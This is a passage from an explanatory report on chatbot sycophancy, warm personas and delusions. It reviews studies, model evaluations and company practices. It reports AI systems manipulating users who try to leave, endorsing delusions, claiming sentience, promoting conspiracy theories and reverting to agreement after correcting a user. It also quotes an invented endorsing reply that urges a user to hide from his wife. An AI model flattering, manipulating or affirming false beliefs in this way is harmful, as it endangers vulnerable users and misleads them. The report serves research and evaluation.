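The chatbot that both praised users and agreed with them seemed the least authentic. Sun and Wang used a statistical model to estimate how this effect on authenticity changed users' trust in the chatbot and their intention to keep using it. They estimate that, through authenticity, agreement lowered both when the chatbot was complimentary but raised both when it was neutral.

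A complimentary chatbot seemed more sincere when it kept its position, which is partly good news for a company that wants a friendly chatbot to challenge people. But people were less irritated and defensive when the chatbot agreed with them, whatever its tone. The neutral chatbot that changed its position to match the user's is particularly worrying because it seemed about as authentic as any of the others while giving users only half the evidence. Removing compliments from a sycophantic chatbot could make its one-sided arguments more persuasive.

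The evidence is thin, though. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The crossover in authenticity was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), and it was little more than half the size Sun and Wang had assumed when planning their sample. The question of whether to welcome self-driving cars has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a friendly chatbot would correct a false belief.

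### A month of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people tire of a friendly persona. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal calculations. Adding it made a large Llama model joke, express emotion, claim to have had personal experiences and show interest in a relationship with the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. This let the researchers set the persona's strength precisely, and users couldn't easily override it by asking the model to behave differently.

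Researchers created five versions of a chatbot, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), and assigned one to each of 2,028 adults. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the distant ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

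Attachment, however, grew over the month, as measured by how sad people said they felt each week when conversations ended. This happened with every version, but faster with the relationship-seeking ones. People who had used those versions also ended up 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than users of the distant ones, but their emotional and social health was no better.

About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a distant one, or for every 11 if those people also discussed emotional topics. The researchers classified people by whether their ratings rose or fell over the month, so many cases may have been mild, and the pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

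Liking, attachment and demand for AI companionship all peaked at moderate friendliness (+0.5), and the strongest version put people off. The researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the median for those released in 2025 was about +0.28. On these figures, companies could still increase attachment by making their chatbots somewhat friendlier.

A company that tested a friendly persona for a day would probably overestimate how much its users will like it a month later. It might still keep those users, because some will have grown attached. The trial can't show how many would stay, because participants had agreed to finish the month-long study, and 89% did. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference, which suggests that memory may do less to make people feel close to a chatbot than one would expect.

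People felt less understood over the month, especially by the friendlier versions. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that agreed with them. Because the studies used different models, countries and topics, these results only hint that agreement keeps its appeal longer than friendliness does.

The trial measured people's feelings and attitudes, not how often each version corrected a mistake. People who spent the month with a relationship-seeking version believed more strongly that AI is really conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100, although most still thought that it isn't. A chatbot that claims to have lived through something is making a false statement, so this part of a persona is a matter of content rather than tone. Claims of sentience were also common in the logs of 19 people with delusions.

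### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A persona can also keep people in a conversation they are trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o chat with them as a simulated user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye with a message from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving.

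| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

These replies sound affectionate but aren't agreeable, because the chatbot objects to the user leaving. A chatbot whose persona depends on closeness can therefore readily argue with people about leaving without ever questioning their beliefs.

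The figures don't show that the companies planned this. A model could have learned to press users to stay from romantic fiction or from users' ratings. But Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressure. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a reply of the same kind and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

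| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies raised engagement, but three of them also made people significantly more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured only messages or minutes would keep replies that could drive customers away. The other two, the complaint about leaving too soon and the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), had no significant effect on that intention. The hint was also the most effective, keeping people for 98 seconds rather than 16.

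Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the pushier replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment was not why people stayed, and three quarters of those who wrote again after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving. The experiment shows that a persona can keep someone from leaving for a minute or so, but not that anyone came back the next day. The hint may also stop working on someone who has heard it ten times and found nothing behind it.

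### The case for letting adults choose

Any single default style will suit some people badly. A person recovering from an abusive relationship may want reassurance that a programmer would find unbearable. Adults already choose between gentle and blunt friends, doctors and newspapers, and a company that forces bluntness on them is treating them as if they couldn't judge what is good for them. Forced bluntness may also drive them to a companion app with weaker safeguards.

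Letting users choose a style can also increase how much chatbots challenge them. In one experiment, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic chatbot over two alternatives. If people like the other 45.4% can select "candid", they will get more pushback than under a compromise default, without imposing it on other users.

The argument works only if people know what they are choosing. Someone who selects "friendly" thinks he is choosing a tone. If that setting also makes the chatbot give more wrong answers about his medicines, he hasn't agreed to that. A company could tell him about the difference, but it would first have to measure it.

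Preferences also depend on what people have been using. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month increased people's interest in AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. If a chatbot is warm by default, using it for a year may be part of why someone later chooses the warm setting.

The most serious objection is that the people at greatest risk may choose the most agreeable style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite estimates that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Suppose that 5% of a company's users are, and that 10% of its chatbot's replies are sycophantic. The company then replaces this default with a friendly style (20% sycophantic) and a candid one (5%). If 80% of the people at risk choose the friendly style, but only 30% of everyone else does, the results are:

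| Users | Sycophantic replies before | Sycophantic replies after |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 10% | 17% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 9.5% |
| All users | 10% | 9.9% |

With these invented numbers, the average improves slightly, but the people who most need challenging get 70% more sycophancy. Nobody seems to have measured which styles people with delusional beliefs choose. Ibrahim and colleagues, who did not study people with delusions, found that sycophancy's effects were not concentrated in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, so a company can't assume it knows who is vulnerable.

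A person's choice of style can also change with his state of mind. The man with the formula might choose "candid" in January, when he wants help with his tax return, and switch to "friendly" in March because the candid version keeps asking about the failed test. He can change the setting in seconds, so he can turn off disagreement when he most needs it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that companies will mainly have to change the models themselves.

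### A choice of tone with a fixed level of challenge

A company could let users choose the chatbot's tone but not whether it corrects them. OpenAI's public rules already let tone vary more freely than truthfulness. With either the "friendly" or the "candid" setting, the chatbot would tell the man that the formula failed on his friend's message. With "friendly", it would also tell him that his weeks of work show real persistence.

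A chatbot could separate tone from content by generating each reply in two stages. The first would determine what is true, what evidence the user should see and what to recommend. The second would put this into the chosen tone, and a final check would compare the two versions to make sure no correction was lost. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used a similar rewriting step to prepare their training data, with instructions to preserve the facts. They found that it was harmful to train a model on the rewritten replies, or to tell it to be warm while it worked out the answer. Rewriting a finished answer might avoid the problem, but they didn't test it as a way to run a chatbot, and it would require more computing for each reply.

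The alternative is to train one model to be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest rewarding both qualities, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement from people such as skilled therapists. They say it is still an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities.

Existing experiments show only that parts of the idea are feasible. Sun and Wang instructed a chatbot to praise people while still giving both sides. Users found it fairly authentic, but it never had to tell anyone they were wrong. A company would need to vary a chatbot's tone while keeping its level of challenge the same. Ibrahim and colleagues did the reverse, giving three chatbots the same instructions on tone but different levels of challenge. Users could tell how much each one validated or challenged them.

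No published test appears to compare how often a commercial chatbot's preset personalities correct false beliefs. A company could easily run one by putting the same false claims to every personality, with and without a sentence saying that the user is sad, and counting the corrections. If each personality failed to correct about 15% of the claims, roughly 9,800 questions per personality would be enough to measure the difference between any two to within one percentage point. The company could then withdraw any personality whose correction rate was more than, say, two points below the others.

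Even if this worked, it might disappoint people like those who chose the sycophantic chatbot over two others given the same instructions on tone. For them, a friendlier tone may not make up for being told they are wrong.

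## Can a chatbot challenge a delusion without driving the user away?

Psychiatrists and therapists often have to disagree with people who can leave. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), clinical guidance for psychosis recommends "non-collusive empathy", in which the clinician acknowledges what the person is experiencing without agreeing with the delusional belief, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help.

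Therapists who use cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis also ask about evidence. They might ask how someone came to a belief and what else could explain the same events. They try to avoid arguing directly against the belief, because the person may defend it harder or stop coming. Trials of this therapy have generally found modest effects on delusions, even after months of sessions, so a chatbot is unlikely to end one with a single good reply. It can more realistically avoid strengthening the belief and help the person stay safe and reach someone who can examine them.

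### One message and four replies

Suppose the man with the encryption formula writes, "It failed on all ten messages, so the agency must be changing my results. I've been up three nights guarding the laptop. My wife thinks I'm ill. Should I go to a motel and not tell her where?" A chatbot could answer in at least four ways:

| Kind of reply | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|
| Endorsing | "Ten failures out of ten can't be chance. Take the laptop, pay cash and tell nobody." |
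| Evasive | "That sounds stressful. Every situation is different, so do what feels right for you." |
| Blunt | "Nobody is changing your results. Your formula doesn't work and you are delusional." |
| Warm but challenging | "Three nights awake and feeling watched sounds frightening. I don't think anyone changed your results, because a formula that doesn't work would also fail ten times. What makes you think it's the agency? Please don't leave without telling your wife where you'll be, and call a doctor today about the lack of sleep." |

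The endorsing reply begins with a true point, that ten failures probably aren't chance, but a broken formula explains them at least as well as an intelligence agency does. The reply also separates the user from his wife, who has noticed that something is wrong.

The evasive reply acknowledges his stress and contains no false claims. But he asked whether he should disappear, and he can easily take "do what feels right" as a yes. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

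The blunt reply is right about the formula, but it includes a diagnosis based on one message, doesn't mention his exhaustion and suggests nothing he can do next. He can easily explain the reply by assuming that the agency has got to the chatbot too.

The warm reply disagrees once, gives a reason and asks a question. If the user answers with more about the agency, the chatbot should stop debating and go back to discussing his sleep and his wife, because those matter most tonight. He may still dislike this reply more than the one that endorses his belief.

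Asking about evidence can also go wrong. Nicholls and colleagues describe a reply in which GPT-5.2 rejected the idea that the world is a simulation but offered the user perceptual tests that could disprove it. A person invested in a delusion may interpret any result as support for it. The test with the friend's message would have suited this man while he was merely mistaken, but now he would probably treat the result as another piece of evidence against the agency.

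If the chatbot has praised the formula for weeks, it also has to explain why it changed its position. Nicholls and colleagues think that a user could experience an abrupt reversal as abandonment or gaslighting. They were most impressed by replies in which the chatbot admitted its part in building the belief, said why it was changing course, and stayed in the conversation. In one, GPT-5.2 apologised and wrote that it should have redirected the user "much more firmly" earlier. Nobody has tested whether real users respond well to such an apology.

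### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

The best evidence that a chatbot can weaken a firm false belief comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

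A 20% fall lowers a belief rating of 80 out of 100 to 64, so most participants still leaned towards their theory, though about a quarter no longer did. That is a large effect for a short conversation, given that many psychologists had expected facts to do little to change such beliefs.

In a follow-up, Costello and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions to find out which part of the conversation mattered. The chatbot lost most of its effect when they stopped it from using facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

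But the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2026 paper, Costello and others told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and people rated it more positively when it promoted the theory. A company that relies on user ratings could therefore end up favouring a chatbot that promotes false beliefs. Encouragingly, GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

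These volunteers are a weak guide to how people in psychosis would respond. They had agreed to discuss their belief, and the researchers paid them to finish. Their theories were mostly about public events, such as the moon landings, and the chatbot could draw on plenty of published evidence about those. A man who thinks an agency alters the files on his laptop holds a belief about his own life, and the chatbot has no published evidence about that.

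A delusion may also rest on experiences that contrary facts don't change. Nicholls and colleagues cite the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur's theory that changes in the brain's dopamine system make ordinary things feel urgent and personally significant, and that the delusion is the person's attempt to explain that feeling. If this is right, a chatbot could refute one explanation and leave the person needing another. They also cite the psychologist Brendan Maher, who argued that people with delusions often reason normally from abnormal premises. So a chatbot shouldn't assume that the man just needs a better argument.

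Lastly, the chatbots in these experiments had no history of agreeing with the volunteers, whereas someone coming out of a delusional spiral has to hear the correction from the same chatbot that called his idea historic.

### Ways to make a chatbot challenge

A company can train a model on examples of people with delusions and the replies it wants them to get, but it is hard to cover situations that nobody thought to include. When the simulated user in Nicholls and colleagues' study proposed giving up his psychiatric medication, all five models advised him to talk to the prescriber first, though GPT-4o accepted that the drugs dulled his perception of the simulation. The three riskier models gave in to him in less familiar situations. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that, after bad publicity, companies had trained their models to handle proposals to stop medication, but they cannot see the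 training data.

The company can also tell the model to challenge users. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried this in a small informal test with simulated users, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5. He told the models to be honest, told them that their engagement had made the user more confident, or had them assess their own replies partway through. Each approach produced explicit pushback, but the models drifted back to affirming the user's original claims within a few turns of the user returning to them.

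The models criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation. He suspects that a brief correction can't outweigh all the earlier replies in which the model agreed, but he hasn't tested this. His explanation fits Mehta and colleagues' analysis of 19 users' logs, in which the chatbot's own past messages were the strongest influence on what it said next.

A company could use this by sending the claim to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't read the conversation. It could also reword the claim as a question. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that Dubois and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy increases when a user makes a statement instead of asking a question, and increases further when the user expresses conviction. Software could turn the man's claim, "The agency must be changing my results", into "Why might a decryption formula fail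 on ten messages out of ten?" before the model judges it.

The rewritten question leaves out the three nights without sleep, so the chatbot would still need the original message to write a humane reply. It would use the rewritten question only to decide what is true. The method also depends on the man making a claim, so if he asks only which motels take cash, there may be nothing to rewrite.

This is why a company also needs to detect risk across a whole conversation. The Seattle firm Mpathic tested six major models on conversations about suicide and eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly. The man might ask on Monday how to turn off location sharing, on Tuesday how long people can go without sleep, and on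 Wednesday about motels. None of these questions is alarming alone. A second program that reads all three could detect the pattern and alert the model, although it would also flag some people with harmless reasons for asking.

Once the company has detected a risk, it can route the conversation to another model. In September 2025 OpenAI said that it would start sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. The evidence that this helps is weak. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 at its default setting and at high reasoning. High reasoning lowered the rate of delusional replies by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.5-point drop to a 0.4-point rise.

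Longer reasoning can also produce better excuses for harmful replies. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of a large Qwen model, which often justified such replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case, the reasoning was that the model should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was "alive" within the story through the user's love.

Routing these conversations to a second model should help if that model handles them better, and it need not be larger or more expensive. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gave delusional replies 11.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But users can notice when a chatbot's manner changes halfway through a conversation. The man with the formula might take the change as proof that the agency had replaced the chatbot.

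### What independent tests found

Nicholls, a psychologist at the City University of New York, and colleagues there and at King's College London wrote 16 messages to provoke particular failures. In one, for example, the user wanted to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for protective ones, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help. These are the averages for the five models, which the team tested in December 2025:

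| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |

The gap between the two safer models and the other three is far too large to be explained by rating style. It shows that a company can build a chatbot that reliably disagrees with this simulated user. The team used only one simulated person and nearly always collected one reply per situation, so the scores don't measure how often each model fails with real people.

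Gemini often tried to keep the user safe while accepting his delusion. It urged him to stay on his medication on the grounds that this would protect his ability to catalogue "glitches" in the simulation. The advice was good, but he could reject it as soon as he decided the simulation worked differently. Claude also occasionally told him that his "awakening" was real while discouraging him from recruiting followers.

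The longer conversation made GPT-4o and Gemini riskier but the two best models safer. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 with no earlier conversation to 2.71 after 50 turns. Without background, it tended to interpret strange statements as philosophy or metaphor, but the earlier turns gave it reasons for concern.

Moore and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4, which gave more delusional replies when it had more of a conversation to read. The test material may explain the difference. Nicholls and colleagues used one conversation that escalated steadily, followed by messages that plainly called for action, while Moore and colleagues used stretches of real conversations from 18 people, many of which were presumably less clear-cut. A good model may recognise a crisis when the history makes it obvious, yet still go along with the user during ordinary messages. The two teams also tested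 different models, so the material may not be the reason.

Moore and colleagues' scores also show why a company shouldn't measure endorsement alone. The original chatbots gave delusional replies in 86.2% of the tested exchanges, which the team selected because they were harmful. When newer models answered the same messages, the figure was 70% for a version of Grok 4.20, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 13% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. By this measure, Qwen did better than GPT-5.4. But like the evasive reply, it seldom helped. In conversations about violence or self-harm, Qwen discouraged harm only 5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

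The largest test comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chinese models reinforced delusions more often and rarely directed users to human support, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*.

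Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the 36% does not estimate the rate among the general public. But it does mean some companies were still releasing models with a serious weakness more than a year after the GPT-4o controversy. Transluce also found that chatbot apps were generally no safer than the versions developers use, apart from their banners with crisis resources.

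Newer models more often mix good and bad advice in one reply. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), they may suggest that a user seek support while also writing the story that encourages his delusion. This is better than bad advice alone, but the user can read the story and ignore the suggestion. Many of the remaining failures occur when the model treats a user's situation as a practical task. For example, the man with the formula could probably still get help with his letter to the security agency if he asked only for better grammar.

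Both large tests used AI models to grade the replies, which is a reason for caution. In *DelusionEval*, the grader agreed with a human majority 77.9% of the time. AI graders and people can disagree much more about subtle qualities. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which tested chatbots on relationship advice, had people and a Claude model score how much the same Gemini 3 Flash replies validated the user. Claude's average scores were between 0.95 and 1, depending on how the user had phrased the question, while the human averages were between 0.34 and 0.62. Large differences between models, like those Transluce reports, should hold despite such errors, but a difference of a few points may not.

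A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. GPT-5.4 was among the best models in *DelusionEval* but had the highest failure rate (58%) in *CAREBench* (2026), a test of safety with children. GPT-5.5 failed 21.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7%. GPT-5.4's two results don't contradict each other, because *CAREBench* covers much more than delusions, including strangers who want to befriend isolated children in online games. But a parent could not infer a model's result on one test from its result on the other.

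### What the companies report

The companies' own figures mostly measure related problems. OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5, according to Hindustan Times. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI also said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT challenges a delusion.

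OpenAI consulted 170 mental health professionals in 2025 and more than 80 licensed experts more recently. They helped it design a test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. Similar qualities separate the warm reply from the evasive one. The test also covers everyday conversations about stress and relationships, which a company might otherwise not check for problems.

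According to Hindustan Times, Google said in April 2026 that it trains Gemini to avoid strengthening false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". Clinicians recommend almost exactly the same approach. Nicholls and colleagues' study cannot show whether the new training worked, because the Gemini model that did badly in it dates from November 2025.

Anthropic examined a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 to learn how people seek personal guidance. Claude was most often sycophantic about relationships, where it agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong or helped users find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness. Anthropic used the findings in training and reports that, when giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and that Opus 4.8 was sycophantic less often still.

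A chatbot that helps someone see romance in a colleague's politeness is encouraging a belief that resembles a recognised delusion, though a milder one, in which a person is convinced that someone is secretly in love with them. Training chatbots on relationship advice may therefore help them respond to some delusions, but Anthropic's figures don't measure that.

It is harder to establish what happens when the user objects to the correction. When Anthropic had newer models take over old conversations that had gone wrong, the models usually failed to redirect them. In Luthra's test, the pushback faded after a few turns. *Sweet Talkers* found that after follow-up questions, Gemini's replies generally became less validating but also more aligned with the user's moral stance, so a reply that sounds tougher may still side with the user.

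### Challenging the wrong person

A chatbot that questions more beliefs will also question more true ones. Suppose a woman writes that her former husband always knows where she has been. This could be a delusion, or he could have put a tracking device in her car. If the chatbot suggests that she is imagining it, she may stop looking for the device. Psychiatrists call this mistake the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general. People dismissed her as deluded when she spoke of illegal activity around the White House, but the Watergate investigation later supported much of what she said.

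The chatbot cannot inspect the car. It has only the user's account and, as Myra Cheng told The Wall Street Journal in an article republished by Hindustan Times, it cannot tell which parts are wrong. It may also reject news more recent than its training data.

In *CAREBench*, GPT-5.5 reinforced a paranoid interpretation of ordinary household sounds. A noise at night might be a burglar or a boiler, so a good reply would ask what the person can hear and whether someone else in the house can check.

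A rough calculation shows why questions are often the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that a belief is false and harmful, *B* the benefit of challenging it if so, and *C* the cost of challenging someone who is right. The challenge is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If flatly contradicting someone has a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1, the chatbot should do it only when *p* is above 10%. Asking a question might have a benefit of 6 and a harm of 0.2, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 3%. These values are invented, but asking is justified at a lower *p* than contradicting whenever a mistaken question offends people much less than a mistaken contradiction does. The chatbot can ask the woman what she has noticed and, whatever the explanation, give her the number of a domestic abuse service that can help her check for trackers.

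A chatbot should show more restraint with religious beliefs. A user who believes that God answers her prayers shares that belief with billions of people, and a chatbot should not treat it as a symptom. If she says that God has told her to stop taking her insulin, the chatbot can discuss the insulin without challenging her faith. It might also suggest that she speak to her priest, who can question the message from within her religion and with an authority that a chatbot lacks.

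Chatbots sometimes mistake fiction for delusion, or the reverse. A novelist doesn't want a lecture on reality whenever her narrator hears voices. But Grok gave some of its worst replies to Nicholls and colleagues' simulated user after noting in its reasoning that he seemed to be role-playing. It never checked, though it could have asked him whether they were writing a story. Nicholls and colleagues also suggest asking, but consider it an incomplete remedy.

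Companies may not notice when they have made a chatbot too quick to disagree. As *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* points out, most sycophancy tests measure how much a model gives way to the user, with zero as the best score. These tests cannot detect a model that tends to disagree with whatever the user says. To do so, they would need matched pairs of true and false claims, so that a model loses points for doubting the woman with the tracker as well as for encouraging the man with the formula. *Lost in Delusion* uses a related design, pairing simulated conversations about delusions with otherwise similar ones without them.

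A reply that suits someone with one condition can harm someone with another. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask whether the door is locked, and each reassuring answer can feed the compulsion. One recent test therefore paired nine chatbots with simulated users who had depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania or insecure attachment. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the 810 conversations lasted at most ten turns each and showed that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns in people with these vulnerabilities.

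### Does a challenge have to sound cold?

GPT-5.2 came after complaints that GPT-5 was cold, but it was still somewhat distant in Nicholls and colleagues' study. It relied on bullet points and numbered lists, and its replies were much longer than the other models'. The researchers worry that this could read like someone working through a manual, and that users who feel handled may ignore the advice.

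Claude Opus 4.5 was about as safe and much warmer. It received the highest warmth score of any model (2.80 out of 3) after the full conversation, when it was also urging the user to get help. GPT-4o had the lowest average warmth and was among the riskiest. Earlier experiments showed that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic, but these results suggest that a company can avoid this with enough work.

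Claude told the user that it cared about him as someone who had walked with him through the conversation. This warmth might make him more willing to call a friend, but it also risks making him want to stay with Claude instead. The study cannot show which would happen, because a researcher invented the user and he never replied.

GPT-5.2 gave the most inventive reply. The user had asked for a letter explaining to his family that reality was a simulation. GPT-5.2 refused and instead drafted a letter telling them that he had been questioning reality, that this scared him and that he needed support. It is far from certain that he would accept this version. But the chatbot kept him engaged by helping with something close to what he wanted, and the letter would have involved his family.

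### Do users leave?

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows people with delusional beliefs after a chatbot challenges them and records who stops using it. Simulated users can't show who would leave, because they keep talking for as long as the researchers have programmed them to. *DelusionEval* returns to the original transcript after each new reply, so it doesn't show how the user would react to the better answer.

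The indirect evidence is mixed. Many people protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and its head of ChatGPT later told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. But some Reddit users said they had left because ChatGPT flattered them. Probably few people in either group were delusional.

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists, and 68% said that their patients felt validated by chatbots. The survey also found that 36% had patients who had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% had patients who had developed distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, so they don't show how many patients were affected. But they do suggest that people who need help are getting something from chatbots that they would miss. These people can also switch to a free rival that agrees with them.

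If someone does leave for a more agreeable chatbot, the challenge may have left him worse off. This gives a company a respectable reason to care about retention. Suppose that each week, a person with a delusion has a chance *h* of seeking help because of what the chatbot says, and that if he doesn't, he has a chance *s* of still using it the following week. The chance that the chatbot eventually gets him to seek help is *h*/(1 − (1 − *h*)*s*). With invented values, the results are:

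| Style | Seeks help in a given week (*h*) | Otherwise stays for another week (*s*) | Eventually seeks help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | 0.5% | 97% | 14% |
| Blunt | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Warm but challenging | 8% | 90% | 47% |

The blunt chatbot is the most persuasive in any one week, but half of the people who don't seek help stop using it before the next. The warm chatbot keeps more users, so it has many more chances to persuade them. If half of its users also left each week, its result would fall to about 15%, so the case for warm challenge depends heavily on how quickly users leave, which nobody has measured. The calculation also ignores what happens to users before they seek help. A man who is about to vanish to a motel may not have several weeks, and the chatbot should then press him to get help today, even if he never opens it again.

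A company would have to interpret its own retention figures with the same care, because they would count the man as a lost user even if he closed the app, told his wife how little he had slept and spent the next month in treatment.

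## What could make a company accept losing some users?

Managers choosing between two versions of a chatbot can see how many users the more challenging one would lose. They usually have no figure for the harm it would prevent, and that harm costs the company little. Internal rules, lawsuits, state attorneys general and new laws can all give them more reason to prevent it, though few of these deal directly with a chatbot that agrees with a delusion.

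### Rules inside the company

A company can set a safety limit that applies however much a chatbot improves retention. For example, it could refuse to release any version that endorses a simulated user's delusion in more than 10% of test conversations. A combined score for safety and retention is weaker, because a large enough gain in retention can make up for a bad safety result.

The limit also has to stay the same from one release to the next. Meta deployed eight versions of its AI characters in about nine months. If a company released versions at that pace under a rule that let each be one percentage point worse than the last, the rate could rise from 10% to 18% without any release breaking the rule.

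Managers also need an estimate of harm alongside the retention figure. Suppose a more challenging chatbot would lose 3 million of a billion weekly users but prevent the delusions of 50,000 people from getting worse. The company would lose 60 users for each person helped, and most of those 60 would use something else. Managers might still reject this trade-off, but without the harm estimate they wouldn't know it existed.

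A longer test can show whether a gain in retention lasts. Suppose 5% of subscribers normally cancel each month. With a more flattering version, 4.5% cancel in the first month, but 5.3% cancel in each later month as users tire of the praise. A one-month test favours the flattering version, yet after a year it has kept 52.5% of its subscribers, compared with 54% for the ordinary one. The company could find this out without delaying the release by keeping a random 1% of users on the old version. But if people don't tire of flattery, a longer test will only strengthen the case for it, and participants in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues did not tire of it.

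Pay also affects whether a company will accept losing users. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo set a goal of 5% more daily users, though The New York Times did not report whether anyone's bonus depended on it. A company could multiply each manager's bonus by a safety score, so that a manager whose version of the chatbot fails on safety gets no bonus, however fast it grows. Executives who own shares would still profit from growth, and OpenAI is preparing to list on the stock market, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

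In November 2025, three former officials of federal consumer protection agencies published 17 recommendations on sycophancy through Georgetown Law (2025). They thought companies unlikely to adopt them voluntarily, because the measures may conflict with how the companies make money. The record so far is mixed:

| Recommendation | What companies have done |
|---|---|
| Withdraw a chatbot if its sycophancy is dangerous | OpenAI withdrew HH within days but went back to GG, which was also sycophantic |
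| Publish safety tests before release, including tests for sycophancy | OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their own results |
| Publish who approved each release | No company appears to do this |
| Avoid rewarding executives for sycophantic designs that raise retention | No company appears to have announced such a rule |
| Test how memory affects sycophancy and publish the results | OpenAI has said that memory sometimes worsens it but has published no controlled comparison |
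| Submit models to independent audits | Groups such as Transluce test models without access to the companies' internal decisions |
| Tell users who received harmful sycophantic replies | No company appears to do this |

Georgetown Law also questioned whether the clinicians who advise OpenAI can change its decisions when their advice would cost it money. Every internal rule has the same weakness, since the people who want to release a version can usually change the rule that blocks it.

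### Two lawsuits about agreement

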